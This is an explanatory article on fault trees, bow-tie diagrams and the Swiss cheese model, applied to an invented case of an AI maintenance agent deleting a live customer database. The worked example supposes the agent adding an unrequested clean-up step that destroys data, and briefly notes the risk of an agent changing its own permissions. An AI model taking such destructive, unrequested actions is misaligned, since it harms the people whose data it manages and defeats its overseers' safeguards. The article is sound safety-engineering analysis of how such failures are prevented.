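# Analysing AI failures with fault trees, bow ties and the Swiss cheese model

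## What the three accident models are

Fault trees, bow-tie diagrams and the Swiss cheese model are ways to break an accident down into its causes and the safeguards that did not stop it. They come from missile engineering, the chemical industry and the psychology of human error, respectively. Nuclear plants, aircraft makers and hospitals have used one or more of them for decades, and researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence.

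An accident model is a general account of how accidents come about. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, argue that a model's assumptions shape the steps of an investigation and, through those steps, its findings. One of their examples is the domino model, which Herbert Heinrich proposed in the 1930s. It depicts an accident as five falling dominoes: a person's social background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or condition, the accident and the injury. Suppose a hospital gives a patient radiation in the wrong place. An investigator using the domino model will focus on the staff member who positioned the patient, and will probably find carelessness. An investigator who thinks in terms of defences will also ask who designed the training and how many people were on shift.

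Wong and Pawlicki cite reviews of health-care investigations that give this argument limited support. The reviews found that it was not uncommon for a team to stop investigating once it had found human error, but a hurried team could do that under any model.

A hazard is a state or activity that can lead to harm if nobody controls it, such as a tank of petrol or an AI agent with permission to delete files. A hazard can exist even when nothing is broken. A barrier is a measure that can stop a chain of events leading to harm, or limit the harm.

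Strictly speaking, only the Swiss cheese model is a general account of accidents. Fault trees and bow ties are methods for diagramming particular accidents, though people often call them models too. Each method relies on its own assumptions about what form a cause takes.

### Fault trees

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The analyst writes the direct causes below the event and connects them to it with a logic gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at causes that need no further breakdown, which are called basic events.

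The safety engineer Clifton Ericson explains the method with a lamp in *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ericson, 2000). A battery, two switches, a wire and a bulb form a single circuit, and the top event is that the light is off when it should be on. A dead battery, a broken wire, a burnt-out bulb or either switch stuck open is enough to cause that, so all five causes connect to one OR gate. Another of Ericson's examples needs an AND gate, because a site loses all power only if the mains supply, the diesel generator and the backup battery are all out. The analyst can use a finished tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. The lamp has five minimal cut sets of one event each, while the site has a single set of three events.

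Ericson credits the invention of fault tree analysis to H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, working with A. Mearns, in about 1961. The US Air Force wanted to know how safe the launch controls of its Minuteman nuclear missile were. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, a Minuteman document from 1963, attributes the concept to a Bell report of 15 September 1962, which is why both 1961 and 1962 appear in histories of the method.

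The sample tree in the Boeing plan has "inadvertent launch" at the top, which Boeing defined as at least the removal of the silo cover and the ignition of the first stage. Three branches lead up to it. In the first, something wrongly starts the proper launch sequence. In the second, random failures produce the launch events without the sequence running. In the third, the sequence starts partway through, after random failures have already completed the steps it skipped. Boeing's ground rules were that the analysis should start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated", and that contractors should assume failures occur at random. These assumptions were workable for electronic parts, whose failure rates Boeing had already tabulated.

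### Event trees and bow ties

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with something that has gone wrong and works forwards through what could happen next, adding a branch wherever a barrier may work or fail. For example, if a tank of flammable liquid leaks and a gas detector closes the valve, the result is a small spill. If the detector does not respond, the vapour may ignite early and cause a flash fire, or ignite late and cause an explosion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) lists both kinds of tree among the established ways of tracing how a hazard leads to harm, and builds on that tradition in its own models of AI risk.

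A bow tie combines the two directions in one diagram. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a 2018 handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute (EI), describes building one by turning a fault tree on its side and connecting it to an event tree at the top event. For the tank, the hazard is the flammable liquid, and the knot in the middle is the moment the liquid escapes. The threats, such as overfilling and corrosion, are on the left. Preventive barriers, such as an automatic cut-off on the filling pump or a lining that resists corrosion, sit between each threat and the knot. The consequences, perhaps a fire or a polluted river, are on the right. Between the knot and the consequences are the recovery barriers, which the handbook calls mitigation barriers. Here they are the gas detector with its valve and a wall around the tank. Each barrier can also have degradation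 factors, which are conditions that weaken it, such as the pump's cut-off going untested for two years.

Merging a fault tree and an event tree into a bow tie loses some information. The bow tie doesn't show gates. Its threats are in effect joined by OR, and each barrier implies an AND, because harm gets past it only if something puts a demand on the barrier and the barrier fails. An event tree can also include circumstances outside anyone's control, such as wind direction, and branches that end well, but CCPS and EI leave both out of a bow tie. They treat it as a qualitative picture of how an organisation controls a hazard it has already identified, and say it is not a method for discovering hazards.

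De Ruijter and Guldenmund's literature review, *The bowtie method*, found no consistent approach to bow ties. Most quantitative bow ties contain a fault tree and an event tree and are used to calculate risk. Qualitative ones use simpler chains of cause and effect to explain risk to an audience. Anyone who receives a bow tie for an AI system should find out which kind it is, because a qualitative one cannot be used to calculate a probability.

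Nobody knows for certain who drew the first bow tie. CCPS and EI say the exact origin is unclear, but give the usual attribution to course notes from a hazard analysis lecture that Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company, is supposed to have given at the University of Queensland in 1979. According to IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a 2017 history by the former ICI engineer Mark Latham, the notes belonged to ICI's own two-week course and reached staff at Queensland only in 2007, which suggests how the Queensland story could have arisen. Latham also reports that a colleague, James Hawksley, remembered David Gill of ICI presenting the bow tie in 1975, but that date rests on one person's memory some forty years later. The Wikipedia article *Bow-tie diagram* mentions sources that point instead to Derek Viner, at a college in Ballarat, Australia, also in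 1979. "ICI, about 1979" is best taken as the date of an early document, not of the invention.

### The Swiss cheese model

The third model, the Swiss cheese model, starts from the defences. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and each weakness in it is a hole. A hole in one slice normally does no damage because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up and leave a clear path from the hazard to the victim.

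AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a short explanation from the US government's health-care research agency, uses the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include the convention for marking left and right on X-rays, the rule for signing the correct site when surgeon and patient first meet, and the operating-room check of the record and the mark. An X-ray labelling error reaches the patient only if the later checks also miss it.

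James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model, pointed out in *Human error* (2000) that the holes, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, shutting and moving, which the drawing cannot show. Defences that stopped an error on Monday may let the same error through on Friday, when the ward is short of staff. Reason traced the holes to active failures, which are errors close to the accident, and to latent conditions, which are weaknesses left by earlier decisions.

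*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the Swiss cheese model to an evening in 1987 when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub and Reason added the holes. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) described the planes and a "trajectory of opportunity" through the defences, but did not mention cheese. The cheese image came from Rob Lee, then head of Australia's air safety investigators, in the early 1990s, and Reason used it in 2000 for an audience of doctors.

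The Swiss cheese model's simplicity has probably helped it spread, but that simplicity also hides disagreements. Larouzee and Le Coze report a 2005 survey in which Thomas Perneger showed the picture, without any text, to health professionals who used it regularly. Most understood the slices and the holes, but only half understood the arrow as a path towards an accident, and few chose an extra barrier as a way to make the system safer. Two people who call an AI incident "a Swiss cheese failure" may mean different things.

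### Before an accident and after one

Analysts use all three models both before and after an accident. Before an accident, the aim is to find every route to harm and judge how likely each one is. Ericson advises starting a fault tree early in a project, while design changes are still cheap. After an accident, only the route that led to it matters. All five branches under the dark lamp are possible causes until someone measures the battery and finds it flat. The investigator can then test the other four, strike out any that the evidence excludes, and spend the remaining effort on why the battery was flat.

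An investigator who knows how an accident ended tends to overestimate how easily people could have seen it coming, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A forecaster has too little evidence to work from. Murray and colleagues, who mainly modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks, had few records of harm directly tied to AI, so they asked experts to estimate ranges and combined these by computer simulation. The resulting number is usable, but it is no more reliable than the experts' judgment.

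Reason saw in 1990 that the two uses depend on each other. He argued that the concept of latent weaknesses would be of little use if investigators could identify them only in hindsight. It needed general indicators that an organisation could check in advance, and evidence connecting those indicators to accidents. He considered his own terms too vague for that at the time.

### Component failure and systemic cause

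A component failure occurs when a part of the system does not do what its specification requires, as with the flat battery. A systemic cause lies in how parts, people and organisations interact, and it can produce an accident even when every part meets its specification.

Fault trees can represent some of this. In one version of Ericson's lamp example, a computer opens the switch at the wrong moment and the light goes out. The switch obeyed a command, so it has not failed, but Ericson calls this a fault, a wider category than failure that covers any undesired state of a part. The analyst then continues down the tree to find out why the computer gave the command.

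Other cases fit a fault tree badly. Wong and Pawlicki describe a radiotherapy clinic where staff do something unsafe, in part because the department's procedure is flawed. The procedure is flawed in part because staff had not reported earlier unsafe acts of the same kind, so managers never learned of the problem. A fault tree can't show this circle of causes because it only runs upwards. To find such a circle, an analyst needs a control structure, which maps who controls what and what information comes back.

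Safety researchers disagree about how much the three models hide. Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, classes fault trees and bow ties as linear methods, which he thinks tend to focus on faulty components and human error. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who developed a rival approach, has dismissed the Swiss cheese model as the domino model in different words. CCPS and EI maintain that a bow tie is neutral, because the mechanism that defeats a barrier can be as complex as the analyst likes. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the Swiss cheese model because it covers the whole organisation, including senior decision-makers. The defenders are right that a careful analyst can include these complexities and organisational factors. The more serious complaint is that a team starting with a blank diagram may not think to look for missing feedback, because none of the three diagrams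 has a place where its absence would be obvious.

### What a learned component changes

The definition of component failure depends on a specification. A valve's specification might require it to close within two seconds of the signal, so a valve that takes five has failed. Many AI systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a written specification. Its developers may set an accuracy target and list forbidden outputs, but no document states the right output for every input.

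A language model that summarises patients' records for doctors might leave out an allergy to penicillin. The summary would be wrong, but whether the model failed as a component depends on what was required of it. If the hospital bought it on the condition that 995 of every 1,000 summaries mention all allergies, then ten omissions in 2,000 summaries are within the requirement, and this may be one of the ten. An analyst who counts the omission as a component failure will draw it as a basic event with a probability of 0.005 and recommend a better model. An analyst who doesn't will look for the cause in the decision to let doctors prescribe from the summaries without a second check.

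Risk models in robotics have a similar gap. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, notes that these models often label only some of a machine's possible states as safe or dangerous. Engineers have to choose whether to treat the unlabelled states as safe until they find a danger, or as unsafe until they have shown otherwise, because the facts don't settle it. Gleirscher takes the first approach because the second can rule out everything the machine might do.

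Boeing's ground rules run into the same difficulty. An analysis that starts from the system "as designed" has to compare behaviour with a design, and much of a learned component's design is not written down. The assumption that failures are random is also doubtful, because a model that misreads an unusual abbreviation for an allergy in one record may well misread it in every record where it occurs. So before anyone writes "model fails" in a box, the analysis should state what standard the model fell short of, who set it, and whether they set it before or after the accident.

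## Building a fault tree for an AI failure

Two US government handbooks explain how to build a fault tree, and most of their instructions work for an AI agent as well as for a reactor. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) is based on a course for staff and contractors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) is a revision for NASA. Early in the Apollo programme, a quantitative risk analysis had given astronauts such a poor chance of reaching the Moon and returning that NASA avoided the method until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

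This example and all its numbers are invented. A software company uses an AI agent for about 100,000 maintenance tasks a year and fears that the agent will one day delete the live customer database. An access rule determines which commands the agent may run, and a human reviewer has to approve any command that deletes data. The company wants to know how often a deletion will get past both safeguards, and what it should fix first.

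### The top event and the boundary

Stamatelatos and colleagues put the objective first, because analysts define the wrong top event "a surprising number of times", usually without having checked with the decision-maker. The company's managers might be worried about a morning without the database, or about never getting it back. If they are worried about never getting it back, the top event would be a permanent loss of the data, and the tree would also need to include the failure of the backups. If they are worried about the deletion itself, the top event is "the agent deletes the live customer database during a task that did not call for it". That label is long, but the handbook advises making the box bigger if necessary, and abbreviating words but never ideas.

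The analyst then decides what belongs to the system, which depends on the problem. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, the system is little more than the telephone on the desk if the bell is too quiet, but it extends to the cables outside if there is static on the line. The company's analyst includes the model, the access rule and the reviewer, and leaves out the cloud provider and anyone who might plant false instructions in the agent's files. The analyst can leave them out as long as the tree records what was assumed about them, here that the cloud service works and nobody has tampered with the task.

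A fault tree describes one configuration of the system at one point in time, so when setting the boundary, the analyst should also record the model version, the agent's standing instructions and its permissions.

### Immediate causes and gates

The main rule for drawing the tree is to "think small" by finding the immediate causes of each event first. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it, and the analyst deals with both possibilities before considering a burst main in the street. An analyst who skips a step can miss a cause, for example by explaining a silent electronic module by "no signal reached it" and forgetting that the module itself may be broken.

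In the company's case, the immediate cause of the top event is that the database server carried out a delete command. The server worked properly, as the lamp switch did when it received a mistimed command, and the handbooks call this a command fault. For it to happen, the agent had to issue the command, the access rule had to permit it and the reviewer had to approve it. The analyst then asks why the agent issued the command. It may have misread an instruction, or it may have added a clean-up step that nobody had asked for. A hurried analyst who wrote "the model misread the instruction" directly under the top event would miss the second reason and both safeguards.

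The finished tree has four basic events, each with a letter:

- The agent deletes the live customer database (AND gate)
  - The agent issues the delete command (OR gate)
    - M: it misreads an instruction
    - C: it adds a mistaken clean-up step
  - A: the access rule wrongly permits the command
  - R: the reviewer approves the command

The handbooks also distinguish primary from secondary faults. A pressure tank that bursts below its rated pressure because of a bad weld has a primary fault, while one that bursts above that pressure has a secondary fault. For the agent, misreading the kind of instruction it was tested on would be a primary fault, and misreading an instruction in an untested language would be a secondary one. The distinction helps check for missing causes, but for a learned component it works only if somebody has written down the range of inputs the component is supposed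 to handle.

Another NASA rule, "No Miracles", forbids the analyst from counting on a lucky breakdown to stop a failure. For example, the agent's connection might sometimes drop before a long deletion can finish, but the analyst must assume it holds. The access rule and the reviewer, by contrast, block the deletion when they work normally. The sequence can continue only if both of them fail, so A and R sit under an AND gate.

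### Where to stop

Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more fault trees go too deep than stop too early. A valve has over a hundred parts, but nobody has good failure data for most of them, and listing them all makes it harder to see that the valve is the problem. They advise stopping at the level with the best data, unless a decision concerns something lower down or the analyst can't show that two events are independent.

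For the agent, that means stopping at M and C. The company can count misread instructions but not failures of single weights inside the model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern neural systems do not break down into working parts the way a power grid does. If the reviewer were a second copy of the same model, the analyst would have to extend the tree further down, because one weakness might cause both M and R.

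### Minimal cut sets

To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes the tree as an equation, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND. If T is the top event, the company's tree becomes:

T = (M + C)·A·R = M·A·R + C·A·R

So the tree has two minimal cut sets, each with three events, and no single mistake is enough to delete the database. If the company gave the agent full permissions and dropped the review, M or C alone would be enough.

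A tree this small hardly needs algebra, but the algebra becomes essential when the same event appears in several places. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through a tree of that kind. With V for a closed valve and P and Q for two failed pumps, it reads:

T = (P + Q + V)·(V + P·Q)

Multiplying this out gives terms such as P·V and Q·V. Two rules shorten the list. An event combined with itself is just that event (V·V = V), and a combination that contains a smaller sufficient one adds nothing (V + P·V = V). The result is T = V + P·Q, so no water flows if the valve is closed or both pumps have failed. If each event has a probability of 0.01, an analyst who skips the reduction and multiplies the probabilities of the two brackets gets about 0.0004, while the correct answer is about 0.0101.

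The same algebra can also show how to prevent the top event. Minimal path sets are the smallest sets of events whose absence guarantees that the top event won't happen. The company has three such sets, so it could prevent A, prevent R, or prevent both M and C. A perfect access rule would be enough by itself. Stopping the model from misreading instructions would not, because it could still add a clean-up step.

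### Probabilities

Vesely and colleagues offer two basic models of component failure. One uses a constant rate per hour, for components that corrode or wear while idle. The other uses a constant probability of failure each time the component has to act, which suits an agent that handles one task after another. The company estimates that, on any task, the agent has a 0.001 probability of misreading an instruction and a 0.0005 probability of adding a mistaken clean-up step, counting only mistakes that lead to a delete command. The access rule permits such a command with probability 0.1, and the reviewer approves a permitted command with probability 0.2.

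The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and then adds up the cut sets:

| Minimal cut set | Probability per task | Deletions in 100,000 tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| M·A·R | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002 | 2 | 67% |
| C·A·R | 0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00001 | 1 | 33% |
| Total | 0.00003 | 3 | 100% |

Adding the cut sets' probabilities counts a task twice if the agent makes both mistakes in it. According to the handbooks, this "rare event approximation" is acceptable when probabilities are below about 0.1, and here it changes the result by only 0.00000001. The 3 in the table is the expected number of deletions in a year, and the chance of at least one is about 95%.

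The multiplication is valid if the company tested the reviewer on wrong commands that had already passed the access rule. If it tested the reviewer separately, the calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. Vesely and colleagues caution that where every cut set has two or more events, as here, dependence between events can make the true figure far higher than the calculated one. They consider such results useful for comparing designs but not as absolute predictions.

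They also write that "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)". They care whether a rate is nearer to one in a thousand or one in ten thousand. Suppose each of the company's four figures could easily be three times too high or too low. An analyst can draw values at random from those ranges, recalculate the tree thousands of times and look at the spread of results, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. In this case, about 90% of the results would fall between roughly 0.5 and 20 deletions a year. Three a year is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it is too uncertain to settle whether the answer is 3 or 4.

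### Ranking the causes

NASA's handbook gives four importance measures. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing a given basic event. Risk reduction worth is how far the top event's probability would fall if the basic event never happened, and risk achievement worth is how far it would rise if the basic event always happened. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the top event's probability changes with the basic event's probability. The table shows risk reduction worth and risk achievement worth as yearly totals, for comparison with the present total of 3.

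| Basic event | Fussell-Vesely | Deletions a year if it never happens | Deletions a year if it always happens | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M: misreads an instruction | 67% | 1 | 2,000 | 0.01999 |
| C: adds a clean-up step | 33% | 2 | 2,000 | 0.01998 |
| A: access rule permits | 100% | 0 | 30 | 0.0003 |
| R: reviewer approves | 100% | 0 | 15 | 0.00015 |

The Fussell-Vesely column adds up to 300% because the events share cut sets. The two safeguards are equally important by that measure and the next, but they differ in the "always happens" column. Switching off the access rule would lead to 30 deletions a year, while doing without the reviewer would lead to 15, so protecting the rule matters more. The same column shows that if a faulty update made the agent issue a wrong delete command in every task, the safeguards would still let 2,000 of those commands through.

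Birnbaum importance ranks M and C highest, but this ranking can mislead because it doesn't account for how rare M and C already are. Cutting M by a tenth would prevent 0.2 deletions a year, while cutting A by a tenth would prevent 0.3. If tightening the access rule takes an afternoon and retraining the model takes months, the company should start with the rule.

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. Importances also tended to fall into groups that differed by factors of ten or more, so poor data usually didn't change the ranking. Most of the gaps in the company's tree are smaller, so it can't rely on its ranking in the same way. A quick sensitivity check is more helpful. Varying C between 0.0001 and 0.001 moves the total only from 2.2 to 4 deletions a year, but varying A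 between 0.01 and 0.5 moves it from 0.3 to 15, so the company should measure the access rule first.

### Errors of degree and shifting error rates

In a fault tree, every event either happens or doesn't. That suits a valve that is supposed to open, but an agent can misread an instruction slightly or badly. If the instruction is to remove customers who have left, the agent might delete closed accounts, accounts with no purchase this year, or every account. Two people reading the same logs could count very different numbers of misreadings, so a misreading probability of 0.001 means little until someone defines what counts as a misreading.

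M covers only misreadings that produce a command to delete the live database, because a boundary based on what the agent does is easier to draw than one based on what it understood. Stamatelatos and colleagues similarly limit which failures they count in an example with two amplifiers, each of which fails with a probability of 0.001. Only a tenth of those failures would bring down the whole system on their own, and counting only these reduces the estimate from 0.002 to 0.0002. The drawback for the company is that an agent which deletes half the customers doesn't trigger the top event, so that failure needs a separate tree if it matters.

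A bigger problem is that an agent's error rate depends on the kind of task. Suppose 98% of tasks are routine, with a misreading rate of 0.0002, and the other 2% are data migrations, with a rate of 0.04. The average is almost exactly 0.001. If migrations grow to 10% of the work, the average rises to about 0.0042, and the company can expect around nine deletions a year instead of three, even though the model hasn't changed and every figure in the original tree was correct when the analyst entered it. The analyst can fix this by splitting M into two basic events, one for each kind of task, but has to know that the distinction matters.

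Updates to the model cause similar trouble. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and new releases can change how an AI system makes decisions, and they conclude that standard calculations of the time between failures are not enough. Fault tree analysis already allows for such changes. Vesely and colleagues wrote in 1981 that a system with a changed part is a new system and needs a new analysis, and NASA's handbook shows how to divide an event into successive periods with different rates. An analyst could give the agent one value of M before an update and another after it. However, a reactor may keep the same pumps for years, whereas a company that rents its model from a supplier may get a new version every few months and have to measure M again each time.

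Wisakanto and colleagues also raise a stronger objection, that an AI system can fail in ways nobody foresaw. Splitting events doesn't help, because analysts can only assign a probability to a branch that is already in the tree.

### Order and timing

Plain AND gates don't represent the order of events. Suppose the reviewer approves the agent's plan at 10:00, the agent adds a clean-up step at 10:05, and the software runs the revised plan without a second review. The reviewer made no mistake, but only the access rule now protects the database. If a fifth of the mistaken clean-up steps are added after approval, the expected number of deletions rises from 3 to 3.8 a year.

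NASA's handbook has a hardware version of this problem. A system has a main unit, a spare and a switch that brings in the spare. If the switch breaks after the spare has taken over, the system keeps running, but if it breaks before the main unit does, the spare is useless. A priority AND gate represents this difference because it produces an output only if its inputs occur in a set order. With constant failure rates, the probability that the switch breaks first is its rate divided by the sum of the switch's and main unit's rates, so a switch that fails a third as often as the main unit will break first one time in four.

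Trees with gates of this kind are called dynamic fault trees. They have two other special gates:

- A functional dependency gate makes several components fail when one trigger event occurs, as when a broken network link cuts off three processors.
- A spare gate brings in reserve units one after another and lets them fail less often while they wait. It could represent a company that switches to a second model when the first is unavailable.

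Functional dependency gates also allow a fault tree to include some causal loops, which are forbidden in an ordinary tree. For example, they can describe cooling and power systems that need each other. These gates would not have helped with the radiotherapy clinic that Wong and Pawlicki described, where the loop included mistakes that nobody reported.

The analyst can often avoid the special gates by writing the order of events into a single basic event, such as "the agent adds a clean-up step after approval", but somebody then has to work out that event's probability. Software for dynamic trees calculates such probabilities automatically by turning the tree into a Markov model, which lists the states the system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. These models get large quickly and need more data than a plain tree, which is a problem for AI agents because data is what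 analysts lack most.

### Missing failure data

Vesely and colleagues reprinted a table of failure rates from an earlier reactor safety study. A pump, for instance, fails to start about once in 1,000 attempts, with a range from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. No comparable table exists for how often AI agents misread instructions.

Software was a weak spot in fault trees long before AI agents. NASA's handbook analyses a made-up computer system, modelling its processors, memory and spares carefully but only assuming a failure probability of 0.03 for the application software. The system's calculated probability of failing in 100 hours is 0.067, so that assumption accounts for nearly half of the result.

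The handbook also ranks sources of failure data. Records of the same component in actual use come first, followed by records of a similar component, tests, the supplier's figures, specialised databases and, last, general handbooks. For the company's agent, the best source is its own logs for the current model version with the current permissions. Logs from the previous version come next, then deliberate tests, with published benchmark scores near the bottom.

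The company could test two of its figures. It could plant 50 wrong delete commands among the reviewer's normal work and count the approvals. Ten approvals would give the 0.2 in the tree, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.33. The agent's error rate is harder to estimate because its errors are rare. If the agent completes 3,000 test tasks without misreading anything, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.001 at 95% confidence. This limit only holds if the test tasks resemble the real ones.

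### Where recent work gets its numbers

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to estimate AI risks without a long record of accidents. Most address larger harms than a lost database, but the company could use parts of each.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which is used in nuclear power and aerospace to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents by combining fault trees, event trees and similar tools. They doubt that precise probabilities are possible for novel AI risks, so their assessors choose from broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten, and write down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. They have turned the procedure into a workbook. The company could use such bands for C, which it has hardly ever seen happen. Documenting a guess makes it easier to challenge, but only a record of outcomes can show whether the framework's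 estimates are accurate.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI aim to quantify the risk of cyberattacks. Their models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate these without AI, then estimate how much AI adds, using benchmark scores so that they can update the estimates when a new model is tested. The estimates come from experts, but because few people know both AI and the relevant field, the researchers also explore using language models as estimators, after comparing them with human experts.

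Murray and colleagues describe the method as validated through extensive application to cyberattacks, with the empirical validation in a companion paper. But they admit that the models are hard to check against reality because little harm has been recorded, which is also why they turned to experts. Applying the method widely shows that it can be carried out, but not that a forecast of, say, a billion dollars in damage is about right.

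*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) traces how a failure spreads through an agent, for example from a corrupted sensor reading to a late decision and then to an unsafe movement. To quantify residual risk, the paper multiplies ratings for the threat's frequency, its severity and three other factors, then divides by the effectiveness of the controls. Effectiveness is calculated with a Markov model, as the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. For a simulated warehouse robot, effectiveness is 1.527 and the probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 0.506 with the controls, which implies about 0.77 without them.

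The robot's overall risk score is 2,563,283. Karim and colleagues say that their scores are not calibrated to money or physical damage and should be used only for comparisons. They ran 5,000 simulated trajectories, which show how the model behaves with the chosen values but not whether those values fit a real robot. The company could use ratios between scores to estimate how much the access rule and the reviewer reduce deletions, without knowing how much a deletion costs.

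For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 problem reports and code fixes from 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents, and examined a sample of 385 by hand. They found 34 types of fault. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats, at 28.0%, and changes in the outside software that an agent relies on, at 21.9%. Of the 145 developers they surveyed, 83.8% said that the list of fault types covered the faults they had met.

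That survey supports the list of fault types, but it gives no failure rates. The 28.0% is a share of reported faults, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without one, so it would be a mistake to put 0.28 into a fault tree. The researchers also removed user mistakes and problems that nobody could reproduce, and some of the developers wanted the list to cover errors of meaning, the kind M describes, in more detail. The company should use the list to look for basic events missing from its tree. For example, an expired login or a wrongly converted date, both found in the study, might make the agent delete the wrong records even if it had understood its instruction.

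*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's open questions, including how to validate a risk model. It finds no consensus on the state of the art, although the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires developers to use it. Its main criticism of classical risk assessment is that it assumes people can specify in advance the ways a system may fail. This criticism has some weight, but it applies more to a widely deployed general-purpose model than to one agent with one database and known permissions. Murray and Wisakanto are co-authors, so the paper is not an independent assessment of their methods, and it aims only to clarify the open questions.

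One approach the paper compares with Murray's is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event can depend on the events before it. The company could use one to record that the reviewer approves 10% of wrong commands on a quiet day and 40% during a migration, and then update both figures as the logs grow. The network would need two numbers for the reviewer where the tree has one, or four if the time of day also mattered. Jackson and colleagues list this among the method's main difficulties, because experts struggle to give well-calibrated estimates for so many conditions.

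## Drawing a bow tie of threats, barriers and consequences

The software company's fault tree stops at the deletion of the live customer database. A bow tie can also show what happens afterwards and who looks after each safeguard.

CCPS and EI work through a pipeline example in eight steps. The team names the hazard and the top event together, then lists the consequences, the threats, the preventive barriers and the recovery barriers. It then adds degradation factors and the measures that counter them, records details of each barrier, such as its owner, and reviews the whole diagram.

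### From threats to consequences

The hazard on a bow tie is usually something the organisation does on purpose. For the company, it is "an AI agent that can run delete commands on the live customer database". "Loss of customer data" would be the wrong label because that is a consequence. CCPS and EI list this mistake among the typical faults of existing bow ties.

The top event belongs at the moment the company loses control of the hazard, which is when the server carries out the agent's wrong command. When the agent issues the command, it is too early, because the access rule and the reviewer can still stop it. The backup has already failed by the time the company discovers that it can't restore the data, so that moment is too late. The fault tree has the same top event, so the estimate of three deletions a year applies to the bow tie too.

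A threat must be able to cause the top event if every barrier on its line fails. The agent's two mistakes, misreading an instruction and adding a clean-up step, meet this test, but "human error" usually doesn't. CCPS and EI advise anyone who wants to list human error as a threat to ask which barrier it would defeat. A reviewer who approves a wrong command defeats the approval barrier, so the analyst attaches that mistake to the barrier as a degradation factor. The same question helps classify "model error". If a second model screens the agent's commands and misses a bad one, the miss is a degradation factor of the screening, whereas the agent's own mistake is a threat because it starts the sequence.

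On the other side of the top event, every deletion interrupts the service, and some also destroy the data for good. The company's bow tie now looks like this:

- Hazard: an AI agent that can run delete commands on the live customer database
- Threats: the agent misreads an instruction, or adds a mistaken clean-up step
- Preventive barriers on both threat lines: the access rule and the reviewer's approval
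- Top event: the agent deletes the live customer database during a task that did not call for it
- Consequence 1: permanent loss of the data, with the backup as recovery barrier
- Consequence 2: hours without service, with no recovery barrier

The last line exposes a gap, because the company has nothing to keep the service running while it restores the data.

### Which safeguards count as barriers

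CCPS and EI set three tests for a barrier:

- It is effective if it can stop the threat on its own or, for a recovery barrier, reduce the consequences. An effective barrier can still fail sometimes.
- It is independent if it has no failure in common with the other barriers. A paper by members of the handbook's team, CCPS and EI, adds that it must be independent of the threat too.
- It is auditable if there is a standard for how well it should perform and a way to check that it does.

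An active barrier, unlike a passive one such as a wall, also needs three working parts to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. For example, an emergency barrier on a pipe consists of a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve that closes when the controller signals it.

CCPS and EI wrote these rules for the process industries, but they transfer fairly easily to AI safeguards. The table applies them to five common safeguards, with the database as the asset to protect.

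| Safeguard | Effective? | Independent? | Auditable? | Place in the bow tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to the model never to delete live data | No, the command still runs if the model ignores it | No, it relies on the model that makes the mistake | Partly, tests can count violations | None, but it makes the threats rarer |
| Output filter | Yes, if it reads database commands and can block them | Doubtful if it runs on a similar model | Yes, with planted commands | Preventive barrier |
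| Access limit | Yes | Yes, if the agent can't change its own permissions | Yes, with planted commands | Preventive barrier |
| Human approval | Yes, if the command waits for the answer | Yes, if the reviewer sees the command and not only the agent's summary of it | Yes, with planted commands | Preventive barrier |
| Backup | Yes, if someone notices the loss in time | Yes, if the agent can't delete the copies | Yes, with test restores | Recovery barrier |

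The written instruction is the item most likely to be misplaced on the diagram. It may well work most of the time, and the company should keep it. But the company measured the agent's error rates with the instruction already in use, so those rates already include its benefit. Drawing the instruction as a further barrier would count that benefit twice.

Even an intact backup also helps only if someone notices the loss before the system overwrites the copy. Suppose the company keeps each copy for seven days and a deletion in a rarely used table goes unnoticed for ten. By then, the system has overwritten every copy made before the deletion. A mirror database that repeats every change within a second would help after a disk failure, but here it would repeat the deletion as well.

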